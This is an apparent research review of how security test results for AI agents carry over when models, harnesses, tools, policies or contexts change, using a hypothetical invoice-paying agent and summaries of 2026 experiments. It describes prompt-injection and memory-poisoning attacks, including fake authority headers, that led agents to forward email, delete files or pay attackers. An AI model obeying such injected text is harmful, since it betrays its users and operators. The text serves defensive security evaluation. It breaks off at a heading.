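# Comparing security evidence for AI agents whose models, tools and operating contexts change independently

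## What is being compared, and why is the comparison hard?

An AI agent is a generative model, usually a language model, joined to software that lets it take actions such as reading a mailbox, querying a database or moving money. US agencies take their definition from the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), issued by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It says an agent system consists of at least one model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools and some discretion in using them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint paper by NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, repeats this definition almost unchanged, replacing "AI" with "SI" for "super intelligence".

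Organisations that run AI agents test them for security, but each result describes the particular combination of model, tools and operating context that they tested. Different companies update these parts on different schedules, often without telling one another. How far a result from one combination applies to the next, or to another company's agent, is an open problem.

### Five components, and who changes them

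NIST's definition names three parts. Two more matter just as much for security, which makes five components.

The model takes in text and produces text, including requests to use a tool. The harness, which NIST calls scaffolding and many papers call a "scaffold", is the software and system prompt around the model. It assembles what the model reads, carries out the tool calls the model requests, feeds the results back and repeats until the task ends. Tools are the programs and services that the harness can call. Policy means the access rules, limits and approval requirements that apply to the agent's actions. The operating context is the data, memory of earlier work, permissions, users and outside systems that the agent encounters while running. An agent deployment is one model with its harness, tools, policy and operating context, as one organisation actually runs them. A configuration is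 a specific combination of component versions.

In a hypothetical example, companies A and B each run an agent that reads email from suppliers and pays their invoices. Both agents use the same model from the same provider but differ in everything else.

| Component | Company A | Company B | Who usually changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The shared model | The shared model | The model provider |
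| Harness | A's own engineers wrote it | B rents it from a vendor | The harness maker |
| Tools | PDF reader, supplier lookup, payments | The same, plus web search and editing of supplier records | The operator of each tool |
| Policy | Limit of $5,000 per payment; a person approves anything over $1,000 | Limit of $20,000 per payment; a person approves anything over $10,000 | The deploying company |
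| Operating context | One mailbox, for invoices only | The whole finance department's mail, old threads included | The deploying company grants access; suppliers and strangers write the mail |

Any row can change while the other four stay the same. The provider may retrain the model and serve the new version under the old name. B's vendor may start showing the model the last twenty messages of a thread instead of the last five. The operator of the PDF reader may start extracting a hidden text layer that it used to drop. A's finance director may raise the payment limit for a busy quarter. The operating context changes even if nobody decides to change it, because new suppliers write in and the agent's memory fills up. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers validate agents, also notes that memory can accumulate stale assumptions and that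 the meaning of a tool's interface can change without announcement.

No single party can see the whole system. The provider knows what it did to the model but nothing about B's mailbox, and B, which knows its own payment limit, can only guess at what its vendor changed last week. Even recording what is running takes work. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, a NIST workshop report on AI incidents stressed that organisations need detailed records of their models, agents, data sources, infrastructure and third-party dependencies. The division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users is also unsettled, and NIST's November 2026 bulletin on that report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, lists it as future work.

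### Controls, claims and evidence

The most important attack on this kind of agent is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, hoping to make it act against its user's wishes. For the invoice agent, this could be a line in a supplier's email telling it to use a different bank account. A successful attack is usually called agent hijacking. The agent has to read email from strangers to do its job, so A can't simply block those emails.

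A control is a measure for preventing, limiting or detecting a security failure. A behavioural control, such as training a model to ignore instructions that arrive inside an email, works only if the model behaves as hoped. An enforced control is a rule that software outside the model applies whatever the model outputs. For example, Company A's payment server refuses any payment above $5,000, whether a careful model, a hijacked model or a clerk sent the request.

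NIST instead groups controls by where they sit, as model-level controls, agent-system controls, and human oversight. This grouping can mislead anyone who wants to know what a control depends on. NIST puts prompt engineering at the system level, alongside restrictions on data and tools. But a line in the system prompt that forbids payments to new accounts works only if the model follows it, so it is a behavioural control even though it sits in the harness. Removing the payment tool's ability to add new accounts is also a system-level control, but it is enforced whatever the model does.

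The distinction was important in the replies to NIST's request, which drew over 80 substantive comments. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a Technology Policy Institute digest of the filings, reports that commenters broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection is the leading threat and that defences inside the model are insufficient. Perplexity and CrowdStrike were among those who wanted at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. Two research organisations cited attacks that adapt to the defence and get past it more than 90% of the time. Filings are advocacy, and some of the filers sell security products, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. If an attacker can usually talk a model out of refusing, its refusal is weak protection for a bank account against instructions in a stranger's email.

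A security claim is a checkable statement about a deployment. "A's agent is secure" isn't one. "No single payment by A's agent exceeds $5,000" is, and so is "an injected instruction gets A's agent to pay the attacker in fewer than 5% of attempts". Evidence is whatever supports such a claim, most often a test result. Suppose that A holds four pieces of evidence, all from the same configuration (the figures are as invented as the company):

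- E1, an injection test of the whole deployment. Testers send 200 emails with hidden instructions, and in 6 cases the agent pays the account that the instructions name.
- E2, a test of the server-side payment limit. Testers send 50 requests above $5,000 straight to the payment server, which refuses all 50.
- E3, a check that the logs are complete. An auditor takes 1,000 payments from the bank statement and finds a log entry for each, with the email that led to it.
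- E4, a test of human approval. Testers slip 40 invoices with planted errors, such as a doubled amount or an altered account number, into the approvers' ordinary queue, and the approvers stop 34.

In E1, 6 of 200 attack attempts reached the harmful outcome as the test defines it, an attack success rate of 3%. A second run of the same 200 emails on the same configuration could easily produce four successes, or nine, because agents can give different outputs from the same inputs. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large AI developers, also raises this variability as a difficulty in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). The rate also covers only the attacks that the testers thought of. FedScoop's *NIST AI center looks for input on agentic AI security, best practices* reports that CAISI concluded from its own early experiments with hijacking that evaluations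 have to adapt in anticipation of weaknesses that nobody yet knows about.

The other three pieces of evidence have less to do with the model's behaviour under attack. E2 bypasses the model entirely. E3 concerns detection. A complete log does not prevent fraud, but without one A might never learn that the other controls had failed. TechNet (2026), a trade association of technology companies, argued to NIST that logging and telemetry let an organisation see whether its controls work as intended in real use. E4 tests a control that depends on both software and a person. The software enforces a pause before a large payment, and the person, who may be tired at the end of the month, then has to notice if an account number is wrong.

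### One deployment over time, and two deployments side by side

Suppose the model provider replaces the model, and Company A wants to know whether its agent is still as secure as it was when A collected E1 to E4. A is comparing one deployment before and after a change. It wrote the harness and sets the policy, so it can hold both fixed. It still has the 200 test emails and can send them again. It can't freeze the operating context, and it has to trust that no tool operator made a change in the same week. If neither the context nor the tools changed, the model is the only one of the five components that differs.

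An insurer that covers both companies against payment fraud has a harder job because it must compare two deployments that share one component and differ in four. Suppose B ran its own injection test and reports an attack success rate of 1%, against A's 3%. B's harness may be better, but its testers may also have written weaker emails, or its old email threads may have given the model enough history to recognise a strange request. The insurer can't tell from the two percentages which of these explains the difference.

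The deployment with the lower attack success rate can also have the larger expected loss. If each successful attack yields one payment at the limit and the approval step never catches it, A's expected loss per attempt is 3% of $5,000, or $150, and B's is 1% of $20,000, or $200. The insurer would want the rates, limits and approval test results together, all for the agents the companies are running this month. Each deployment keeps changing after its test, so anyone comparing two deployments faces the before-and-after problem for both.

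Testing every configuration is impractical. If each of the five components has three versions, there are 3⁵ = 243 configurations. Running E1 on all of them would take 48,600 malicious emails, and running E4 on all of them would put 9,720 planted errors in front of the approvers, who also have to review real invoices.

No deployment passes through all 243 configurations. If each of the five components is updated twice, and the updates arrive one at a time, A's agent goes through only eleven, which is a manageable number to test. But A doesn't control the order of the updates. Even if each component's own versions arrive in sequence, the ten updates can arrive in 113,400 different orders, so A can't know in advance which eleven configurations to test. It has to test after each change, which it can do only if it hears about the change. Three versions is also a low figure for the operating context,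 which changes slightly with every email.

A smaller plan would test each version of each component separately, which takes 15 tests instead of 243. This works well for much ordinary software, with integration tests added for a limited set of interactions. Mirto and colleagues argue that it is not enough for agents, because failures often arise from the way planning, memory, tools and users work together and don't show up in any part alone. For example, a model that ignores hidden instructions in short emails may follow them when a new harness includes a forty-page thread in its input. The 15 tests would be nearly enough if such effects were small, but Mirto and colleagues synthesize other people's work without measuring the effects, so they leave open how large they are.

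### What NIST asked, and what researchers have studied

In January 2026, CAISI asked industry about a version of this problem. Its request covered agents whose actions make lasting changes outside the agent system, which would include agents that pay invoices. In question 2(b), CAISI asked how much the effectiveness of controls could vary with changes to the model's capability, the scaffold, tool use, deployment method and use case. This is very close to the before-and-after comparison, except that the list omits policy, presumably because CAISI counted approvals and permissions as controls. CAISI also asked how to patch or update agents over their lifetime, how to assess the security of a particular agent system, and what documentation from developers of models and other components would help the companies that build on them.

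NIST marked nine questions as priorities for respondents with limited time. These included how to assess a particular system, but not the questions about varying effectiveness, updates or upstream documentation. Some respondents addressed question 2(b) even though it was not a priority. Wallsten and Oh Lam's index of filings lists it by number for Cognition AI, Lockheed Martin and the Foundation for American Innovation. Many others, including Amazon and Microsoft, addressed the questions on security practices as a group.

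NIST published its summary of the responses in May 2026 as NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). The abstract reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worry about those threats holds back adoption. It covers assessment only in general terms, reporting that commenters agreed the fundamentals of cybersecurity remain relevant but will need adapting to deal with agents satisfactorily. Commenters saw roles for government that included providing guidance on implementation, helping with information sharing, and promoting standards.

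Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Google's filing asked for benchmarks made for agents, while researchers at Princeton wanted protocols for evaluating reliability. The Princeton researchers argued that critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability and that today's agents fall short. Standardised evaluation was among the most common requests. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes comments from two industry coalitions that are closer to the present problem. The coalitions recommended that organisations examine how autonomy, tool use and the operating environment affect the harm an agent could do. Better tests would help A and B, but each test would still produce a result for only one configuration.

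There is also little research on this point. Mirto and colleagues screened 4,767 records published between January 2019 and March 2026, kept 262 papers on validating agentic systems, and assigned each paper one main subject.

| Main subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 105 | 40.1% |
| Safety, including security against attack | 61 | 23.3% |
| Several agents acting together | 47 | 17.9% |
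| Regulation | 35 | 13.4% |
| Validity over time | 14 | 5.3% |

"Validity over time" covers whether evidence still holds after updates, drift, accumulated memory or a changed workflow. The survey's term for the failure is "evidence decay", which happens when people had good grounds to judge a system acceptable, but its circumstances have since changed and that judgement no longer has the same support. Even a recent test is out of date if the harness has changed since it was run.

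The exact figure of 14 is uncertain. One reviewer did all the screening, and nobody rechecked a sample of the rejected records. A second reviewer independently labelled the same 262 papers and put 10 under validity over time; after the two reconciled their differences, the number was 15. The counts also measure how much has been published, not how good it is. Still, validity over time comes last or ties for last in every alternative count of the full collection that the survey reports. It was the main subject of 7 of the 53 papers from before 2025 but only 7 of the 209 since then, while work on behaviour grew from 14 papers to 91.

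The count of 14 papers is probably too high for security evidence about language-model agents in particular. Eight of the 14 contribute assurance cases, which are structured arguments linking claims to evidence, and Mirto and colleagues trace most of the assurance-case work in their collection to autonomous and safety-critical systems such as vehicles and industrial plant. The count may also miss some relevant papers, since a paper on how security tests age could have been classified under safety.

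The survey has no category for side-by-side comparisons of two organisations' deployments. Benchmarks come closest, and 97 of the 105 papers on behaviour contribute one. A benchmark tests different agents on the same tasks, usually in an environment its designers supply. Companies A and B could both run their shared model through such a benchmark and get the same score, but the insurer would learn nothing new about A's $5,000 limit or B's open mailbox.

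## How far do test results move when one component changes?

Mirto and colleagues argued that an agent's components affect one another, but left open how much. Company A needs to know whether an attack success rate of 3% would become 4% or 40% if the provider replaced the model. In the relevant experiments, researchers change one component, keep the others as constant as they can, and run the same test again. The experiments described here all date from 2026, and only some measure security.

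### The harness

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to six models in four ways. The first was a direct call with only a system prompt. In the second, a common design called ReAct, the model alternated between reasoning and tool calls for up to five rounds. In the third, a multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first could revise once. In the fourth, map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the same model answered them, and a final call combined the answers.

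The 2,617 questions came from benchmarks on four subjects: social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user holds), and telling dangerous requests from harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench, which mostly measure over-refusal). Gringras kept 60,112 of the 62,808 answers. Of the discarded answers, 2,000 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the intended Gemini 3 Pro, even though the experiment was designed to hold the model fixed.

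The table gives the share of safe answers under direct calls and the change, in percentage points, under each harness. The last column covers only the sycophancy questions.

| Model | Direct, all benchmarks | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
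| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | +0.4 |

Across all models, the effects of ReAct and the multi-agent harness both fell within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. The ReAct result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the harness called the model again only after a tool call, and only 3,517 of the 14,441 runs with a record of their rounds contain one. In the other three quarters or so, the model answered in a single call, much as it would have without a harness. An agent that pays invoices calls tools far more often, so the result may not apply to it.

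Map-reduce lowered the pooled share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). Gringras used Opus 4.6 as the main model for building the test software, which could have favoured that model, but the share still fell by 5.6 points when Opus was excluded.

Gringras also reports that the choice of harness explains 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The harness still matters, because the rate of safe answers is about seven points lower with one of the four harnesses, a difference a company would certainly notice. Its share of the variance is small because individual answers vary so much. Each answer counts as either safe or unsafe, and about 74% are safe, so the variance of a single answer is 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19. The four pooled rates (75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%) have a variance of about 0.0009, which is less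 than half a percent of 0.19.

Averaging over models hides even more. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's score from 49.0% to 32.2% and raised Llama 4's from 11.0% to 29.8%, but the average over five models moved by only 0.4 points. Llama 4's gain and Opus's loss cancel, so the average doesn't show the effect on the model a company deploys.

Changes also cancel out between questions. Gringras included a control set of factual questions about AI, with no safety content. On these, map-reduce changed the scores of 30.9% of the items but moved the total by only 0.8 points. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. But if A changes its harness, repeats E1 and again gets six successes in 200, the six successful emails may be different from those in the first run.

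Gringras computed a generalizability coefficient to test whether one combined score could rank models reliably. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how far differences in a score reflect the models rather than the conditions of measurement. The estimate was 0.251, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval is too wide to tell whether the combined score is nearly worthless or very good, and Gringras concludes that nobody should approve or reject a deployment based on that score.

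Map-reduce had a much larger effect than the other two, largely because it changed the question. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but the calls that answered the sub-questions usually didn't include the choices. In the 723 map-reduce calls that Gringras logged, markers of answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the calls that answered the sub-questions. The final call included the choices again, so the model had to fit answers to an open question into them.

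Gringras then ran a version of map-reduce that included the answer choices in every call, on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus answered 189 safely in direct calls, 157 under the original map-reduce, and 186 with the choices restored. DeepSeek's counts were 162, 101 and 141, and Llama 4's were 158, 143 and 143. The missing choices therefore seem to account for most of the loss in Opus and DeepSeek and none of it in Llama 4, although restoring them also changed the prompt in other ways. Results can also differ between harnesses of the same type. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce lost 28 points, while a map-reduce chain in LangChain, a widely used framework, lost 4. LangChain's version includes the original question in each call.

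A much smaller edit to a harness can also move test results. In a separate experiment of 14,400 runs, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the instructions for reviewing an answer. Mild review instructions moved accuracy on BBQ by less than 4 points in every model. Insistent instructions to look for bias lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral, partly because the models began to answer "cannot be determined" when the passage contained the answer. Insistent instructions to look for misconceptions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA in all six, by as much as 18.7 points. The results are descriptive, without significance tests. B would probably regard its agent as unchanged if its vendor rewrote one such instruction.

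These questions measure bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal, not security controls. There is no attacker, and the tools are a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. The closest result to a security finding is that Llama 4 refused 94.4% of unsafe prompts in direct calls and 83.2% under map-reduce. It is reasonable to infer that a harness that drops or rearranges part of the input would also affect prompt injection. The direction of that effect is unknown, since the harness could drop the attacker's text or the sentence that would have exposed it.

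*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured attacks directly, using 120 cases in which an agent works through a realistic professional workspace and encounters hostile text in a file of working instructions (a "skill"), an email from a trusted sender, or a web page. An attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful action, such as putting the attacker's value into a draft email. The paper reports the majority result from three runs of each case. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the attack success rate was 40.0% in OpenClaw (an open-source personal assistant), 45.8% in NemoClaw (NVIDIA's sandboxed version of OpenClaw), and 48.6% in Nanobot (a lighter framework). The most dangerous channel also changed, from skill files in OpenClaw (55.0%, compared with 45.0% for email) to email in Nanobot (62.5%, compared with 50.0% for skill files).

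Wei and colleagues conclude that safety is a property of the model and framework together. That may well be true, but their figures for the three harnesses support it only weakly. With 40 cases per channel, every percentage should be a multiple of 2.5, but the Nanobot and NemoClaw results include 33.3%, 58.3% and 20.8%. All the figures for those two harnesses fit 24 cases per channel, or 72 in total (35 of 72 is 48.6%), although the reported total of 2,520 runs implies 120 cases for each harness. If Nanobot and NemoClaw were tested on only 72 cases, the three harnesses were not all tested on the same cases. A rough 95% interval for the difference between OpenClaw and Nanobot would then run from 6 points in Nanobot's favour to 23 points in OpenClaw's. Even with 120 cases for both, the same method would not rule out no difference, though a case-by-case comparison might be more precise.

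### The model

Wei and colleagues provide better evidence about models than about harnesses. They ran five models on the same 120 cases in OpenClaw, and the attack success rate ranged from 40.0% for Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did so in at least 60% of the cases designed to make it do so.

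However, these models come from different companies, and Company A is more likely to get a newer version from its current provider. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested a series of such versions against an attack on an agent's long-term memory. The attacker plants a document among those the agent searches, with an instruction to copy outgoing email to an outside address. In the first session, the agent reads the document and may save the instruction to memory. Two unrelated sessions follow. In the fourth, the user asks for a draft of a status email, and the attack succeeds if the agent sends a copy to the attacker.

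| OpenAI model, in order of release | User asks for a draft | User supplies the content and asks the agent to send it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 of 10 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 1 of 10 | not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 of 10 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 40 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 of 40 | not tested |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0 of 40 | 5 of 20 |

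The results in the middle column do not follow the order of release. A company that moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have gone from one successful attack in ten to ten in ten. With only ten runs, the true rate behind "1 of 10" could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, but chance can't plausibly explain that jump. The cause is less clear. Leong reached the models through a hosted service under their public names, and neither Leong nor a company using the model in the same way can distinguish a change in training from a change in how the provider configured or served it.

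The experiment shows that we can't assume a new version is at least as secure as the old one without testing it. It covers only one attack in one wording, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 is safer than GPT-5.1 in general.

### The tools

One of the cleanest experiments on tools came from a bug in an earlier round of the memory study. The software that connected the models to the memory tool shifted the arguments of each call by one place, so the tool saved a label and discarded the attacker's instruction. After fixing this, Leong ran GPT-5.1 ten times, and the attack succeeded every time. Leong then put the bug back in the same script on the same day, with the same model, harness, prompts and documents, and the attack failed all ten times. A tester with the broken tool would have reported that the agent was secure, and an ordinary bug fix by the tool's operator would then have made the report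 false. Leong withdrew the earlier figures and retested all 29 hosted models.

A tool can affect the result even if the model never calls it. Leong tested whether an agent would resist the attack without the tool for recalling saved facts, running six models 40 times each with the tool removed. In the first session, the agent only has to read documents and save what it finds, so it has no reason to recall anything. Yet five of the six models saved far less often without the recall tool, four of them not at all and the fifth in 30% of runs. With nothing saved, their attack success rate was zero, the same result a working defence would give. The sixth model still saved in every run, and the attack succeeded in 22 of 40.

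Leong doesn't establish why this happens. But the list of available tools is part of the text the model reads, so removing a tool changes the model's input, even if the model would never have used that tool. A tool's replies are also part of the input. During development, the tool for drafting emails replied "Task complete", and models that were about to send the email stopped there. Leong changed the reply to prompt the model to send the draft, because the old wording made models look safer than they were. For Company A, an update to the supplier lookup, which E1 never examined, could therefore change E1's result.

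### The operating context

The right-hand column of the table above shows results after the user's request changed. In the original test, the user asked only for a draft and gave the agent nothing to put in it. No attack on GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40 runs each, but GPT-5.4 never sent any email. When Leong supplied three project updates and asked the agent to send the message, GPT-5.4 copied the attacker in on every run. Successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 0 of 40 runs to 6 of 20. Leong designed this follow-up after seeing the first results and changed both the content and the permission to send, so the results don't show which change mattered. If A's staff used to ask the agent for "a list of payments to make" and now ask it to pay, a good test result might no longer hold, even though nobody at A would call that change an update.

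Attack success also varied with what the agent had saved in memory. For GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku 4.5, Leong checked what the first session had left there. The attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 runs where the memory held a plain instruction to forward email, and in none of the 23 where it held a warning, a note asking for verification, or nothing about the address. This is a correlation, since the model itself wrote the note. Even so, two deployments with the same version of every component can differ in what an earlier session saved.

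A companion study, *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026), varies the text in memory directly. It tests a file-management agent whose memory holds two conflicting records, one telling it to preserve the files and one, written by the attacker, telling it to delete them. When the attacker's record carried a header claiming high authority, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all issued the delete command in every one of 150 trials. Without the header, they did so in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively. Adding a few words to one record therefore raised the deletion rate by 38 to 100 percentage points, depending on the model.

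Leong found that the arrangement of the messages also matters. Whether a model issued the command depended jointly on how the test assembled the final turn of the conversation, which model received it, the wording of the request, the system prompt and the period in which the test ran. A harness that moves a stored record from one message to another can therefore change the attack rate even if the record's text stays the same, and a result on one model doesn't establish how another will behave.

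Leong calls the two system prompts in this study policies. One did not prohibit deletion, while the other granted read-only access and forbade deletion. The failures largely disappeared under the second prompt. Despite the name, even that prompt is only a behavioural control, so the results don't show how an access rule enforced by software would perform.

Two other findings suggest that these differences should be read cautiously. Leong scored the same 14,294 trials by three rules for what counts as a deletion and got average rates of 1.21%, 12.9% and 20.2%. In the memory study, one open model, Qwen-3.5-122B, sent email to the attacker in 60 of 60 runs after one start of the server software and in none of 5 after another, with the same weights, prompts and software version. Leong tried to isolate the cause and couldn't. A before-and-after test on such a model could show a large difference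 even if the change being tested had no effect.

### Two components at once

The 15-test plan tests each component separately, so it relies on the components' effects being roughly additive. If a new model raises the attack success rate by two percentage points and a new harness raises it by three, A can expect the two together to raise it by about five. Checking whether the effects are additive requires testing every version of one component with every version of the other.

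Few of the experiments here test security across most combinations of components. Wei and colleagues tested five models in one harness and one model in three, covering 7 of the 15 possible combinations, so their results don't show whether Nanobot would also be worse than OpenClaw for GPT-5.1. Gringras tested almost every combination of model and harness and found strong interactions between them, but used questions without an attacker.

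Leong's memory study has the clearest crossed results on attacks. Leong tested two OpenAI models and changed the system prompt or the tools only in the last session.

| Change in the last session | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| System prompt forbids acting on rules from memory | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Recall tool removed | 0 of 95 | 74 of 99 |
| Recall tool and document search removed | 0 of 173 | 0 of 285 |

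With no defence, the tests show no difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. The prohibition in the system prompt stops every attack on GPT-5.1 and none on GPT-4.1-mini, while removing the recall tool has nearly the opposite effect. Without that tool, GPT-5.1 could not look up the saved instruction, so it searched the document store, found the attacker's original and followed that. A company that tested its defence on one of these models and then switched to the other could therefore go from no successful attacks to a majority succeeding. Adding the separate effects of changing the model and adding a defence would not predict this, because changing the model makes no difference when there is no defence.

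Leong collected the last two rows in July, before fixing the memory tool, and the first two in September, so comparisons between the two pairs are only approximate. The result for GPT-5.1 without the recall tool also depends on how the test was set up. In another version, Leong removed the tool from all four sessions and left out a sentence telling the agent not to ask for clarification, and the attack succeeded in none of ten runs.

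A larger experiment in the same study tested nine open models with each of six defences and with no defence, in 5,040 runs that included controls without an attack. The results were mostly the same across models. Four filters, two on the user's request and two on the retrieved documents, stopped no attacks on any model, while removing the recall tool stopped every attack on eight of the nine. This is weaker evidence that some results carry over between models than the number of runs suggests. Leong chose the nine because they were vulnerable, six belong to the Qwen family, and nearly every combination gave the same outcome in all 40 runs, so the effective sample is closer to nine than to 5,040. When Leong removed the recall tool from three other models, made by Mistral, OpenAI and Z.AI and run on Amazon's cloud service, the attack still succeeded in 39, 22 and 13 of 40 runs respectively.

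### What is established for security

The evidence is strongest for the effect of changing the model. Two research groups, using different attacks, found differences between models that chance can't explain. Leong's results for successive OpenAI models show that such differences also occur when upgrading to a newer model from the same provider.

There is evidence that changing an agent's tools or operating context can have large effects. In particular cases, a bug in a tool, a tool's mere presence on a list, or a change in the user's request moved attack success from zero to 100%, or from 100% to zero. How often this happens is unknown. All of these results come from one researcher, Leong, who used simulated email and file agents and has already had to correct the headline figures of both papers. Nobody has independently replicated the results.

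The claim that the harness matters for security is still mostly an inference. Gringras shows convincingly that the harness affects other measures, such as bias and sycophancy. The direct evidence from attacks is an 8.6-point gap that could be noise and Leong's single example of a system prompt that protects one model but not another.

None of these experiments changed the policy, for example by raising a payment limit or relaxing an approval rule, and then repeated the same attacks. When A's finance director raises the limit for a busy quarter, A can calculate how much more a single fraudulent payment could cost, but it has no data on whether the approvers will catch as many errors as they did in E4.

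## Which evidence still holds after the model is replaced?

If the provider replaces the model, Company A can still rely on E2's result, because E2 tested the payment server's $5,000 limit without involving a model. E1's attack success rate of 3% measures how one particular model handled the test emails, so it may be a poor guide to how the next version will behave. In Leong's tests of successive OpenAI models, one upgrade took the attack from one success in ten to ten in ten.

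In general form, the argument is a product of two shares:

attack success rate = share of attempts in which the model proposes the harmful action × share of those proposals that the controls let through

A behavioural control reduces how often the model proposes an action, so a new model can undo its effect. An enforced control limits how many of those proposals are carried out. If a rule refuses every instance of the action, the action is never carried out, even if the new model proposes it every time.

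After the replacement, A therefore still knows from E2 that a fraudulent payment can't exceed $5,000, but it no longer knows how likely one is. On the assumptions used earlier, the expected loss per attempt was $150 with the old model. With an untested model it could be anything from zero to $5,000, and A has to repeat E1 to narrow that range.

The argument fails if the agent can move money by a route that bypasses the payment server. It also fails if the server relies on something the model can write, such as a field stating that finance has approved the payment. It doesn't help if the rule allows the harm that A is worried about. A new model can expose these existing weaknesses, for example by using a second payment route that the old model never tried.

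### Two defences with the same score

*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compares two pairs of defences that both reached an attack success rate of zero. The test agent stores outside content in its memory, then handles a user's task by calling tools that can transfer money, send email, delete files or post comments. Yin wrote 30 malicious scenarios and ran each with 12 versions of the injected instruction, for 360 attempts per configuration. The tests also included 20 ordinary tasks. An attack counted as successful only if it changed something, such as the ledger or the files.

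One pair was a keyword filter and a system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in outside content. The other was a set of checks on each call's arguments, such as a list of approved recipients, and a confirmation gate, which refuses any high-risk call unless the platform has recorded the user's confirmation. Text claiming that the user has confirmed has no effect on the gate.

| Model | Defences | Harmful call proposed | Attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
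|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | None | 49.2% | 33.3% | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-chat | Prompt and keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-chat | Gate and argument checks | 49.7% | 0% | 20 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 32.8% | 25.3% | 20 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt and keyword filter | 1.4% | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gate and argument checks | 31.7% | 0% | 20 of 20 |

With the gate, DeepSeek-chat proposed the harmful call in 179 attempts, and the software blocked every one. With the prompt and filter, it still proposed the call in 84 attempts but mostly left the arguments empty, so there was nothing to execute. It also failed every ordinary task.

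The keyword filter contributed little. By itself it let 20.0% of attacks through, and when the attacker could reword the instruction after each refusal, attacks had succeeded in 83.3% of scenarios by the seventh round. The filter runs outside the model, but it checks wording, which both the attacker and the model can change. An enforced control needs to depend on something they can't change, such as the amount of a payment or a record that only the platform can write.

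Both attack success rates stayed at zero when Yin replaced DeepSeek-chat with Llama. The swap therefore didn't break the behavioural defence, and the rates give no reason to prefer either pair. The counts are also weak evidence by themselves, because zero successes in 30 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%, four times the rate A measured in E1. If all 360 attempts were independent, the upper limit would be about 1%, but the 12 versions of each scenario are likely to succeed or fail together.

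Reading the gate's rule shows that no model output will create a confirmation in the platform's records, even with models and attacks that Yin never tried. The test only had to show that the software follows the rule, which it did for 179 harmful proposals from one model and 114 from the other. The zero result for the prompt has no such support, because another model might fill in the arguments, and reading the prompt doesn't show whether it will.

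On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, attacks on DeepSeek-chat succeeded in 11 of 576 attempts against the prompt-based defence and 3 of 576 against the gate and checks. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056), and Yin changed the tasks and attacks here but not the model. There is better evidence that a behavioural control can stop working when the model is replaced. For example, Leong's system prompt protected GPT-5.1 but not GPT-4.1-mini. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested the same protective prompt on two Qwen2.5 models. Attack success fell from 86% to 55% on the larger model but only from 66% to 65% on the smaller.

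### Enforcement at the tool boundary

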